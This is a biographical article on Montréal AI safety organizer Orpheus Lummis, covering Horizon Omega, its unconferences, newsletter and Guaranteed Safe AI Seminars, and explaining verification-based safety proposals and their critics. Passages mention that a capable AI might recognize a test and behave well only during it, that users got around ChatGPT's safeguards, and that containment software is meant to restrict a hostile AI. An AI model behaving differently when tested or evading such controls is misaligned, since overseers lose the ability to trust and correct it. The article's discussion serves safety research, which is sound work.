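# Orpheus Lummis: Montréal AI safety organizer and founder of Horizon Omega

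## Background and first AI safety events, 2018 to 2022

Orpheus Lummis is a software developer in Montréal, Canada, who organizes events for people working on AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. They founded Horizon Omega (HΩ), a Canadian non-profit that aims to reduce risks from advanced AI. Under its name, they run the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, a series of online research talks, and Ω Labs, a coworking and event space that opened on 1 May 2026, according to *Ω Labs is open in Montréal* (Lummis, 2026). On the social network Bluesky, Lummis (2025) describes the work as "convenings, coordination, software". It began in 2018 with a reading group at Mila, the Quebec AI research institute, and the first of three small meetings that Lummis organized alongside NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

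### AI safety and Montréal

AI safety researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend, and keep doing so as they become more capable. *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, grouped the technical problems under specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means defining what a system is for. It fails when the system pursues the literal objective in a way nobody wanted, as when a program rewarded for clicks learns to promote outrage. Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbances, and assurance covers monitoring and controlling a system while it runs. The workshop's organizers expected many existing faults to get worse as AI advanced, since better systems can find cleverer ways to exploit a badly stated objective. Some people in the field fear human extinction, and others work mainly on governance, meaning the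 laws, standards and agreements that constrain AI developers. Lummis's events have been open to all these groups.

An organizer puts these people in contact and does the practical work this requires, such as arranging a room, a date, a list of names and lunch. In *Announcing Horizon Omega*, the text that later launched HΩ, Lummis argued that AI safety had plenty of talented people, but that operational bottlenecks, weak coordination and scarce resources often slowed them down. This is plausible for a young field whose members worked far apart, and where a student who wanted to join might not have known anyone. It is also hard to test, because working out who deserves credit for a new researcher's interest, or for a collaboration that began over lunch, is much harder than counting papers. The same difficulty applies to most claims about Lummis's work.

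Montréal matters to the field chiefly because of Mila, the institute Yoshua Bengio founded, which has drawn many AI students and researchers to the city. Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies current AI systems. He did not make the dangers of AI a main concern of his research until 2023, so a safety organizer in 2018 had researchers nearby but not the institutions that came later. IVADO's *AI Safety and Alignment* describes one of these, a research cluster where Université de Montréal researchers study biases in language models and vulnerabilities in AI agents that browse the web. The hosts of a local discussion evening, *Quel rôle pour Montréal en sûreté de l'IA?*, counted at least seven organizations in the city with an interest in AI safety, ethics or governance, including HΩ, and asked whether they functioned as a community or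 were "just co-located".

### Software projects and the Mila reading group

The fullest biographical note on Lummis is a single paragraph, *Orpheus Lummis*, on the wiki of Quorum1, a group Lummis joined in July 2024. It describes Lummis as a software developer and entrepreneur interested in computing, AI safety, consciousness and "civilizational flourishing". It also mentions two projects outside the safety work: Covalence, a "collaborative framework", and Coincidence, a "matchmaking AI". The note is warm in tone but gives no users or results for either project. It also gives no dates, so the projects may have preceded the safety events or run alongside them. Matchmaking is a recurring interest for Lummis. Participants at Lummis's 2022 unconference booked one-on-one meetings through an app, and the organizers of the 2024 Virtual AI Safety Unconference (VAISU) built their own matching system.

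The Quorum1 note and Lummis's profiles on Bluesky and the funding website Manifund do not mention education, earlier employment, or how or why Lummis came to AI safety. Lummis's own participation in research projects, as distinct from hosting other people's, is recorded only later. In a Manifund comment, Lummis wrote that they took part in AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams take on a research project, in 2024 and returned in 2025 to lead a team.

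The only source for the reading group at Mila is one line in a funding proposal that Horizon Events, the name under which HΩ ran its events work, posted on Manifund in late 2024. The proposal's track record lists an AI safety reading group in 2018 with David Krueger and unnamed others. Reading groups cost almost nothing to run and introduce students to subjects that their courses may not cover. What this group read, how often it met and how Lummis and Krueger divided the work are unknown.

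Krueger was a well-placed partner. The notes to a Future of Life Institute podcast on the AI advances of 2018 describe him as a PhD candidate at Mila who worked on deep learning and AI safety, and who had worked with the safety teams at DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. In an older Mila profile, Krueger wrote that he had run reading groups at the institute, which gives Lummis's line some indirect support. However, those groups covered AI ethics and ways of tackling global governance problems, and the profile does not mention Lummis, so they may have been different groups. Krueger is now an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal, where, according to Mila, his work focuses on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI.

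Lummis has kept to this small format. At Ω Labs in 2026, they presented a paper on the risks of many AI systems interacting. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance lists 14 attendees on its page for the evening, *AI Safety Papers We Love #1*. The plan was for 25 minutes of presentation and 45 minutes of open discussion.

### The unconferences at NeurIPS

An unconference is a meeting where participants propose and lead the sessions, rather than mostly listening to speakers a committee picked months ahead. The organizers supply the rooms and time slots, and anyone who wants to discuss a problem can offer to host a session on it.

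Machine learning researchers knew the unconference format before Lummis took it up. OpenAI hosted an unconference in 2016 with volunteer moderators and two-hour blocks on broad topics, including one on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI unconference on machine learning* (2016), written by one of the safety block's moderators, describes it as a broad introductory question-and-answer session that ranged from value alignment (getting a system's goals to match human ones) to the use of AI in weapons. The moderator had more interesting conversations at the unconference than at other conferences, but also more "auditory overload". The sessions that worked best had smaller groups and someone diligently writing the main points on a whiteboard. The event's 2018 successor took place at Google's Toronto office on 30 November and 1 December, with Ian Goodfellow and Geoffrey Hinton among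 the organizers. Its notes, the *Self-Organizing Conference on Machine Learning 2018* (2019), describe several hour-long sessions running at once on topics that participants had nominated.

Lummis's version was a separate AI safety meeting held alongside NeurIPS, which Partnership on AI's *Join PAI at NeurIPS 2019* (2019) called "the largest international AI gathering in the world". Safety researchers work on several continents, and a small free event could hardly pay to fly them in, but many of them travel to NeurIPS anyway. In 2018 the conference met in Lummis's own city, Montréal, from 3 to 8 December, according to its proceedings, edited by Samy Bengio, Wallach and colleagues (2018).

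Lummis was one of several people organizing AI safety events in Montréal that winter. On 1 December, two other local groups, Montreal AI Ethics and Altruisme Efficace Québec, hosted Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute at the Université de Montréal. His talk, *Towards High-Assurance Advanced AI Systems*, covered ways of monitoring and controlling advanced AI, with as much time for questions as for the lecture.

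The first two unconferences, in 2018 and in 2019, when NeurIPS moved to Vancouver, are barely documented. Horizon Events says in its fundraising material that the series "gathered many important AI safety folks" but gives no attendance figures. One possible attendee was Peter Eckersley, the computer scientist behind the AI Objectives Institute. After Eckersley died in 2022, Lummis recalled first meeting him at an AI safety event Lummis had organized in 2018, but did not say whether it was the unconference. The two last talked in late July 2022, when they caught up on each other's histories and compared projects. Lummis described an acquaintance and did not mention any work they did together.

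Another group ran a longer event, the Technical AI Safety Unconference (TAISU), over four days in August 2019 at a hotel in Blackpool, England. Its contact was Linda Linsefors, who later advised Horizon Events. The schedule began empty, and attendees needed some prior involvement with AI safety so that discussion could start at a high level. Lummis's series had no edition in 2020 or 2021, when NeurIPS met online.

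It returned on Monday 28 November 2022 in New Orleans, and this is the one edition whose workings are on record. Lummis announced it three weeks ahead in *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022* (2022). The event was private and free, for at most 100 people, who applied through a form and learned the exact address only after registering. Lummis organized it with Mauricio H. Luduena, in partnership with the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and Nisan Stiennon paid for it. Applicants could offer to lead a half-hour discussion or to give a ten-minute "lightning" talk, and the organizers invited other ideas too. The day ran as follows:

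| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 9:00–9:30 | Opening and breakfast |
| 9:30–12:00 | Facilitated discussions and one-on-one meetings |
| 12:00–13:30 | Lightning talks over lunch |
| 13:30–15:30 | Facilitated discussions and one-on-one meetings |
| 15:30–16:00 | Closing |

Four and a half of the seven hours went to discussions and one-on-ones, and the lunch break had room for at most nine lightning talks. Participants used an app called Swapcard to book meetings with each other and sign up for discussions. The day was more structured than the empty schedule at Blackpool, and probably had to be, since the event lasted only one day. It had no entry requirement like TAISU's. Instead, Lummis, who signed the announcement as Orpheus, offered a short list of background readings, from an introduction to AI risk by the Center for AI Safety to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

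NeurIPS 2022 also included an official Workshop on Machine Learning Safety, where Krueger was among the speakers, with *Sources of Specification Failure*. An official workshop gives researchers an audience and a line on their CV, so the reason to hold a private meeting nearby had to be the conversation.

One potential participant replied to the announcement by asking whether many people had committed to come and what experience the organizers had with AI safety or research events. The commenter wrote that the idea sounded great in principle but the plan looked "worryingly vague and last-minute", and wanted evidence of a critical mass before signing up. Lummis apologized for not having put the event together earlier and added details of the 2018 and 2019 editions, testimonials from past attendees, and information about the organizers. By then, the only flight that worked for the commenter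 had sold out. Lummis also forgot at first to open the event's online chat room, so people who tried to join got an error message.

The criticism was fair. An unconference has no programme to advertise, so a newcomer can judge it only by who else is coming, and three weeks is short notice to arrange a trip. The announcement did name the employers and universities of confirmed participants, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Mila, Stanford and Oxford. Such a list shows the event's reach but gives little indication of its size, since one person is enough to put an institution on it. Lummis's later summaries do not include an attendance figure for New Orleans.

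### The testimonials

Lummis first used testimonials to reassure a doubtful reader, and later to raise money. Horizon Events printed four in its funding proposal, two from 2018 and two from 2022. None describes the 2019 edition. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford, called the 2018 event a great way to meet the best people in the area. Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, singled out its small discussion groups, which had exposed him to new perspectives. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, found the 2022 meeting helpful for keeping up with the field and for "launching collaborations", but did not name any.

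Aaron Tucker's account is the only one of the four with some weight. Tucker wrote in 2022 that the 2018 event had been extremely helpful for meeting people who worked on AI safety, and that it "played a large role in my decision to go to graduate school" in the subject. The other three recall a pleasant and useful day, whereas Tucker describes an effect on a career, four years later, when the first enthusiasm would have had time to fade. If a free event moved even one capable person into the field, it may well have been worth running. Still, this is one person's memory of their own reasons, and someone who goes to an AI safety meeting is probably leaning towards the field already. Tucker might have enrolled anyway, a little later or through another meeting.

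The organizer also chose which quotations to print, in a document asking for money. It includes no one who was bored or made no useful contacts, and readers cannot tell whether Tucker's case was one of ten or the only one. A survey of everyone who came would have helped. The organizers ran one after VAISU, and Horizon Omega's *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective* includes the unflattering answers. No such survey is public for the three meetings at NeurIPS.

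Gleave's praise for small groups matches what the moderator at OpenAI's unconference noticed in 2016, and together the two accounts are better evidence for the format than any single event. Gleave went on to co-found FAR.AI, a research non-profit that has run its own alignment workshops just before NeurIPS, including the *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* in New Orleans and the *San Diego Alignment Workshop* in December 2025, which set aside time for breakout discussions and one-on-ones. Neither workshop's page mentions Lummis's unconferences, and several people could have independently thought of meeting next to the field's biggest conference. Lummis's unconferences moved online after New Orleans.

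## The founding of Horizon Omega and its first projects, 2023 to 2025

In mid-2023, the organizers of the NeurIPS unconferences tried to turn an occasional event into a permanent organization. On Manifund, AI Safety Events (2023) asked for $25,000 to $100,000 to cover the rest of the year. The group listed the three unconferences and a social event on machine learning safety at NeurIPS 2022 as its past work. With a minimal grant, it expected to run another unconference at NeurIPS 2023, hire an operations generalist, and start a worldwide tracker of AI safety events with a newsletter. If things went unusually well, it would also hold a retreat for independent researchers. The group was operating on "minimal self-funding", and its budget included the cost of legal registration in Canada.

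The newsletter appeared that December. The NeurIPS meeting apparently did not take place, since Horizon Events later listed only the 2018, 2019 and 2022 editions. The plan to register an organization went ahead under a new name, Horizon Omega.

### A platform for other people's projects

Lummis probably launched Horizon Omega (HΩ) between July 2023 and March 2024. His announcement is undated, but the AI Safety Events proposal, which cites an analysis from July 2023, does not mention HΩ, and HΩ was posting on Bluesky by 10 March 2024. HΩ probably incorporated in 2024. Its corporation number is 1584536-0, according to *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2026*, a later funding proposal on Manifund. The company directory federalcorporation.ca lists an unrelated Ontario company with a lower number that incorporated on 3 January 2024, so HΩ incorporated later if the numbers run in order. HΩ was a legal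 entity by the time it sought donations that November. It is a tax-exempt non-profit but tells donors that it cannot issue tax receipts, so giving to it costs them more than giving the same sum to a registered charity.

Lummis proposed a "decentralized, expert-driven collaboration platform" to remove bottlenecks in AI safety research. HΩ would first ask AI safety experts which operational projects the field most needed. It would then recruit teams for those projects and give them guidance and resources, but let them organize themselves. The teams would use events and a common knowledge system to share what they learned. Finally, HΩ would monitor each project and adjust its support as circumstances changed.

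The second step is the weak point, because recruiting capable people and getting them to run projects for one another is itself a coordination problem, probably a harder one than organizing a conference. A new organization with little money had few ways to solve it.

Lummis also set a high standard for judging the results. HΩ was to speed up AI safety research measurably, as shown by expert assessments and publication data, and to reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe, as estimated through risk assessments. Horizon Omega's *Theory of Change* proposed four more practical counts: active projects, projects that won outside funding with HΩ's help, new members with relevant expertise, and good research outputs and tools. Three of the four depended on "predefined criteria" that HΩ did not specify there. In its later reviews, HΩ instead published registrations, subscriber numbers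 and survey answers, which are reasonable things for an events organizer to count but weak evidence of whether research went faster.

On an undated version of its home page, Horizon Omega described itself as a "collaborative network" that people could apply to join. It supported four projects: Horizon Events, the events tracker, a community website for provably safe AI, and the matchmaking system Coincidence. It named two member organizations, Covalence and Atlas Computing. Most of these projects and organizations had ties to Lummis, whom Quorum1 credits with Covalence, Coincidence and Horizon Events. Atlas Computing was a client of Horizon Events.

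Events became the main activity. On 9 June 2024, Horizon Events introduced itself as a "non-profit consultancy", meaning it managed events for research groups as well as running its own. Six people worked with Lummis that year, according to Horizon Events' proposal for 2025 funding, *Non-profit facilitating progress in AI safety R&D through events* (2024). Diego Jiménez and Arjun Yadav helped run events, Pascal Huynh and Manuela García worked on design, and Linda Linsefors and Nicolas Grenier were advisers.

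The Horizon Events name then gradually fell out of use. In October 2025 HΩ updated its website to express its purpose more clearly, and its *HΩ 2025 Review* gives the mission as reducing risks from advanced AI "through collaboration, research, and education". The wording is broad, and HΩ mostly helped other people present and discuss their research. A technical working group of its own was still only a possibility for 2026. Even so, the new wording fits HΩ's work better than the founding announcement did, because it no longer describes HΩ as a platform that would find and staff the field's most important projects.

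### The Virtual AI Safety Unconference

VAISU, which ran online from 23 to 26 May 2024, drew more registrations than any other single event HΩ reported in these years. AI Safety Camp, which had started the online series with Linsefors, organized the event with HΩ and paid some of the team's stipends. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supported work on AI and other long-term risks, paid for more of the organizers' time. The team announced the event ten weeks ahead, up from three weeks for the New Orleans event.

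VAISU's *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024* invited people to attend, give a talk or propose a session on how to keep AI systems safe "in the short and long term". Topics included interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it) and governance. The organizers wrote an algorithm that built the timetable from participants' preferences and availability. Participants also elected the ten best sessions, for which HΩ offered a prize worth US$2,000. The winners included Steve Omohundro's talk on provably safe AI and sessions on hidden reasoning in language models, public perceptions of conscious AI, and local community building.

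At most a quarter of the people who registered for the 2024 event participated in its sessions. According to Horizon Omega, about 400 registered, 140 to 150 joined the event's chat server, and roughly 60 to 100 took part. Such a drop is to be expected at a free online event. Registrations were up more than 40% from about 280 in 2023, while the number of sessions went from 41 to 40. Without a count of active participants for 2023, it is impossible to tell whether participation also grew.

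In its funding proposal, Horizon Events reported that 95% of survey respondents found VAISU a net positive. Nineteen people had answered. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| Answer, compared with what they would otherwise have done | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat of a net positive | 63% | 12 |
| Significantly more valuable | 21% | 4 |
| A game changer, for their career or otherwise | 11% | 2 |
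| A waste of time | 5% | 1 |

The question was a good one because respondents had to compare the event with another use of their time, which is a stricter test than whether they enjoyed it. But most of the 95% chose the mildest positive answer. Even if the organizers had drawn the 19 respondents at random, the sample was so small that the true share of satisfied participants could plausibly have been as low as 74%. The respondents were in fact volunteers who had attended 4.5 sessions on average, and someone who looked in once and left was probably less likely to fill in the form. The survey is fair evidence that VAISU was useful to some of its keener participants, two of whom found it very useful, but it cannot show what the typical participant gained, let alone the typical registrant.

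The estimate of 30 to 100 new connections came from the same form. Respondents reported an average of 1.8 new contacts they expected to stay in touch with. HΩ did not publish the rest of the calculation, but the range can be roughly reconstructed by multiplying 1.8 by the 19 respondents, which gives 34, and by 60 active participants, which gives 108. The upper figure therefore assumes that people who did not answer the survey made as many contacts as those who did. It may also count some connections twice, once for each person. The lower figure is safer, but it too records what people intended just after the event. HΩ called these "we'll-stay-in-touch" connections in the retrospective, whereas the funding proposal describes them as professional connections "formed", which is a stronger claim.

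The organizers called their matchmaking system weak and blamed a "lack of foresight" in not asking participants for enough information on the registration form and not setting aside enough time to build the system. This was a serious failure for an event meant partly to build a network, and it is hard to repair once registration has closed. The organizers also wanted to attract more senior researchers and settle on a clearer method for managing the event. Overall, they judged the event a net positive and considered it an achievement to have continued the series at all.

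### The events newsletter

The newsletter was a smaller project that helped people new to AI safety find courses, conferences and fellowships before their deadlines. Horizon Events shared an edition of the *AI Safety Events Tracker*, a list of upcoming events and open calls, on 10 December 2023. The tracker later became the weekly *AI Safety Events & Training*, which had more than 950 subscribers and about 27,000 post views by November 2024.

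In a comment on the 2025 funding proposal, Chris Leong vouched for the newsletter's quality and asked how Horizon Events planned to reach more readers. Lummis replied that growth so far had been organic and that the newsletter could probably benefit two or three times as many people (Horizon Events, 2024). They planned to ask members of safety teams at AI companies and universities to share it with colleagues, and to have it added to guides for new researchers. By the next fall the reader count was still only "1000+", so the effort either did not happen or brought in few readers.

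That fall HΩ handed the newsletter to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites and other shared resources for people in AI safety. In *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (2024), the fund's managers credited the non-profit with building or helping to maintain about 15 projects. They also reported a grant of $99,330, which included a year's pay for the equivalent of 1.25 full-time staff. Some of the managers worried that the non-profit was trying to do too much.

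The newsletter, AISafety.com's *AI Safety Events & Training* (2026), was still coming out weekly in June 2026, after the move. The 12 June issue listed three new events and two training programmes. Many volunteer projects end when their founder runs out of time, so the newsletter's continuation without Lummis is better evidence of its usefulness than the subscriber count.

### Money and the plans for 2025

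HΩ has never had much money. The organizers funded most of the work in 2024 themselves. LTFF supported VAISU and gave $6,000 for six months of the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, and VAISU participants donated hundreds of dollars in total. LTFF has since closed, and its parent organization replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

In November 2024 Horizon Events asked for donations for 2025 and set out two budgets. With $3,000, Lummis would work a day and a half a week to keep the unconference, twelve seminars and the newsletter going. This was about $38 per working day, so Lummis would in effect have donated most of their time. With more than $35,000, Horizon Events would also hold regular events in Montréal, and other team members could work on the projects. Even the larger budget was modest compared with the $25,000 to $100,000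 that AI Safety Events had sought for half a year in 2023.

Horizon Events also warned that the plan could fail through lack of funding, poor attendance or a "single point of failure", since a burnt-out or injured organizer could stop everything. The last warning was apt, because the grant would mainly pay Lummis and the other helpers seem to have come and gone. HΩ's review of 2025 thanks six volunteers by first name, and none of the names match the previous year's team.

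Several people endorsed the proposal in comments. Most had some connection to the work: Omohundro and Rafael Kaufmann had spoken at the seminars, and Manuela García Toro appears to be the team's graphic designer. Their praise did not bring in a budget. In its next proposal, HΩ reported that it had raised no funds in the previous twelve months, and volunteers ran the organization throughout 2025. The plans and the results for that year compare as follows:

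| Project | Goal for 2025 | Reported at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars | 12 seminars | 6 talks |
| AI Safety Unconference | 3 days online, more than 500 registrations | None listed; planned for 2026 as a hybrid event |
| Newsletter | Weekly issues and faster growth | More than 1,000 subscribers; transferred in the fall |
| Montréal events | Monthly talks, if funding allowed | 18 talks and workshops and a hackathon, from September |

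Horizon Events held only half the planned seminars and did not hold the unconference, though both were part of the cheaper plan it had said it could carry out for $3,000 and Lummis's own time. The Montréal events went well beyond their target without the larger budget they were supposed to depend on. A shortage of money therefore cannot fully explain the shortfall in the cheaper plan, and Lummis evidently put much of their effort into Montréal that year.

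The kind of work involved probably mattered too. A volunteer can organize evening talks one at a time, but an unconference for 500 people needs many organizers at once. The 2023 edition had 14 volunteers and two staff. For the next one, HΩ wanted money for staff, a custom web application, and food and venues at local sites, but it had not found any by the end of 2025. The Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars were the only HΩ project with funding for the year ahead.

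## The Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, 2024 to 2026

Lummis launched the series in April 2024 as the Provable AI Safety Seminars. That month, researchers met in Berkeley after independently arriving at similar ideas for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, according to FAR.AI's *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*. They called this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI, and Lummis soon renamed the series after it. Horizon Events wrote in *Announcing the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars* (2024) that the new name better reflected the breadth of the research.

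The workshop led to a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Lummis is not among its 17 authors but has promoted the idea through the seminars and presented it at a Montréal meetup in September 2025.

### World model, specification and verifier

AI developers mostly check their systems by testing them, which includes red-teaming, where people try to provoke bad behaviour. A system that passes may still have faults the testers missed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

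Tests can also provide estimates of how often a system fails. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably low, but only on roads like the ones it was tested on. The estimate may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. A more capable system might recognize a test and behave well only during it.

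The authors want developers of dangerous systems to provide an argument that covers every situation within a stated model, including those nobody thought to test. This takes three components:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. It is used to work out what would happen if the AI took a given action.
- The **safety specification** defines in formal terms which effects are acceptable.
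- The **verifier** checks the AI, or a single output, against the specification using the world model. It produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure, that other people can audit.

"Guaranteed" is a strong word, because the guarantee may be only a probability, such as a chance of failure below 1%, and it always depends on the world model. The paper calculates that if the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that minimum is about 90% after 100 steps and about 37% after 1,000.

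The authors rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc testing is level 1 and basic automated red-teaming is level 4. They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee, but acknowledge that reaching it takes a lot of specialist work even for fairly simple software.

### A plan for deleting a file

Agustín Martinez Suñé, a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, gave the January 2025 seminar on using PDDL planning to make language-model agents safe. These agents are text-generating AIs that can also act, for instance by running commands on a computer. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a formal notation for describing a planning problem's starting conditions, goal and available actions, including what each action requires and changes. A conventional program called a solver then searches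 for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. University of Colorado Boulder's *Thinking fast and slow LLMs and PDDL* (2024) recommends combining language models with PDDL planning because ChatGPT makes mistakes even in a simple block-stacking puzzle.

To see how the three components fit together, suppose a language-model agent has to free up space on an office computer by removing a large report that has no backup. The world model contains two actions: "back up" creates a copy of a file, and "delete" removes the original. The safety specification is that every file must always exist as an original or a copy. The verifier works out the state of the computer after each action in every plan the agent proposes. It rejects "delete the report", because no copy would remain, and accepts "back up the report, then delete it". However often the agent proposes the first plan, the computer never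 carries it out, which an instruction to be careful would not guarantee.

Now suppose the backup disk is full and the copying fails without an error message. The world model wrongly includes a copy, so the proof is valid under that model, the verifier approves the deletion, and the report is lost. The specification could also be incomplete. This one does not forbid the agent from sending the report to a stranger.

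In *An End-to-end Planning Framework with Agentic LLMs and PDDL* (2025), language models write and refine the PDDL description of a planning problem before a solver works on it. This saves people a lot of work, but if the models describe the problem incorrectly, the solver may find a valid plan that doesn't solve the intended problem.

### Bengio's worst-case bound

Yoshua Bengio's seminar on 14 November 2024 dealt with uncertainty about the world model. Lummis (2024) announced in *GSAI Seminar November 2024* that Bengio would discuss whether an AI trained only to estimate the probability of an answer, given a question and some data, would be safer than other systems. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had set out the mathematics that August in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*

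The authors compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk of an action, a relaxed majority can outvote the one person who correctly foresees a disaster. The safer rule is to go by the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible. In simple form:

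P(harm, if the true theory holds) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any plausible theory

This inequality holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of error the designer will accept. The system ranks theories by their posterior probability, meaning their probability given the data. It counts a theory as plausible if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guarantee requires α to be smaller than δ times the probability the system initially gave the true theory.

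Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the risk of an action under each is 1%, 2% and 40%, respectively. The weighted average is 3.2%, so a system that blocks actions with an estimated risk above 10% would allow this one. If α is 0.04, the third theory counts as plausible, the bound is 40% and the system blocks the action. If α is 0.1, the third theory does not count and the bound falls to 2%.

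The choice of α therefore matters a great deal, as a small experiment showed. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options to collect rewards, but a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. With α near zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, while with α near one, it rarely rejected any and the agent often caused an explosion. At values in between, the safeguard performed about as well as simple averaging.

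The experiment began with 1,024 equally likely possibilities, so a 95% guarantee would need an α below about 0.00005, and at values that low the agent can do almost nothing. At higher values of α, the bound held more often than guaranteed, but when α was large the safeguard usually underestimated the risk of the truly dangerous actions. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among the open problems. The method also requires the true theory to be among those considered, and enough computing power to estimate all these probabilities.

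### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson made the most detailed case against the approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated specification. Dickson's basic objection is that such proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain bugs but could not show that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

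Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell. The necessary measurements do not exist either. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that the DNA proposal would require something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

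Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be useful without being precise, as long as it is sound, meaning that everything it implies about the world is true. A model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a part with a melting point of 80 degrees will not melt. To show that a virus cannot infect people, Ammann would check whether any of its proteins could let it into a human cell, without simulating the rest of the body. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

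This answers the claim that a safety proof needs a complete simulation, but not all of Dickson's objection. Dickson had also mentioned that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert harmful DNA into cells, which would make the virus's ability to enter a cell irrelevant. The harder question is whether a model can be cautious enough to be true and still permit anything useful. One commenter on Ammann's post called the idea that this is feasible "risible". Bengio's experiment ran into the same difficulty on a very small scale.

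Ammann's reply on specifications is more persuasive because it limits the goal to marking certain states as off limits, such as an overloaded power line, rather than defining everything people value. Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots, since language is too open-ended, and recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and secure software. A monitor could watch for departures from the model and hand control to a simpler backup system. The approach is therefore a useful branch of safety engineering, but far from a general solution for advanced AI.

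Dickson has two remaining objections. He expects AI to help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications. Ammann responds that she expects AI assistants to draft models that human experts then check. Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine is the one described in its proof. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and hardware that people can trust not to have been tampered with, though such hardware is itself a demanding condition.

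Ammann reported that language models' success rate on miniF2F, a theorem-proving benchmark, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Even if proofs become easy to produce, people will still have to justify the specification and the world model to which a proof applies.

Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois was the speaker for the 14 May 2026 seminar, which Lummis (2026) announced in *GSAI Seminar May 2026*. He presented methods for certifying particular properties of language models, such as whether they write secure code or how likely they are to give catastrophic answers in a conversation. These methods undercut another common objection, that large neural networks are too complex to verify at all. However, they certify only a model's outputs, while the full framework is also meant to cover the effects of those outputs in the world.

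### Talks and speakers

Each seminar lasts an hour, half presentation and half discussion. Seminars are usually held at 1 p.m. Eastern on the second Thursday of the month, and the organizers post the recordings on YouTube, according to Lummis (2025), in *Speaker recommendations for the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars*. The series was meant to be monthly, but it had eight talks in 2024, with a two-month break after the main organizer had an accident, and six in 2025. Lummis began 2025 by inviting people to monthly talks in *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2025*, but the *guaranteed-safe-ai* mailing list has no seminar announcement for the months between January and July.

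The seminars have had strong speakers, and at least four of the framework paper's authors have taken part: Bengio, Steve Omohundro, Clark Barrett and Tan Zhi Xuan. Tan's July 2025 talk, *Engineering Rational Cooperative AI via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, described agents that learn cooperative social norms by watching others. Louis Jaburi spoke about using interpretability to write shorter proofs of how well a model performs. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Épiphanie Gédéon proposed building AI systems out of plain code, and an independent researcher known as GasStationManager discussed AI systems that write code without making things up.

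The latest identifiable session is Royce Moon's *Containment Verification*. Its page has no date, but the paper appeared in May 2026, so the talk probably took place that June or later. Moon, of Enclave Intelligence, verifies the software through which an AI acts and makes no assumptions about the AI itself. The proof applies even to a hostile superintelligence, as long as it can act only through that software. This approach is a more ambitious version of the checker in the file example and has a similar limit. If the software restricts an agent to sending email, the email may still deceive its reader.

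The seminars probably do more for people with few connections than for well-known researchers, who had other places to present this work. Bengio, Omohundro and Barrett all spoke at the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit in San Francisco in March 2025. In a comment on Manifund, a scientist who had moved into AI safety from another field called the seminars a crucial chance to network and present research.

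The seminars may also have led to a little practical support among participants. In late January 2025, Martinez Suñé told the mailing list about SafePlanBench, a project in progress, and Evan Miyazono, who had spoken at a seminar the year before, contributed the first $500. The two might have been in touch without the seminars.

### The size of the audience

The annual figures come from Lummis (2024), in *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2024 review*, and from Horizon Omega's review of 2025:

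| Period | Talks | RSVPs | RSVPs per talk | Subscribers at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2024 | 8 | about 490 | about 61 | about 230 |
| 2025 | 6 | 249 | about 42 | 289 |

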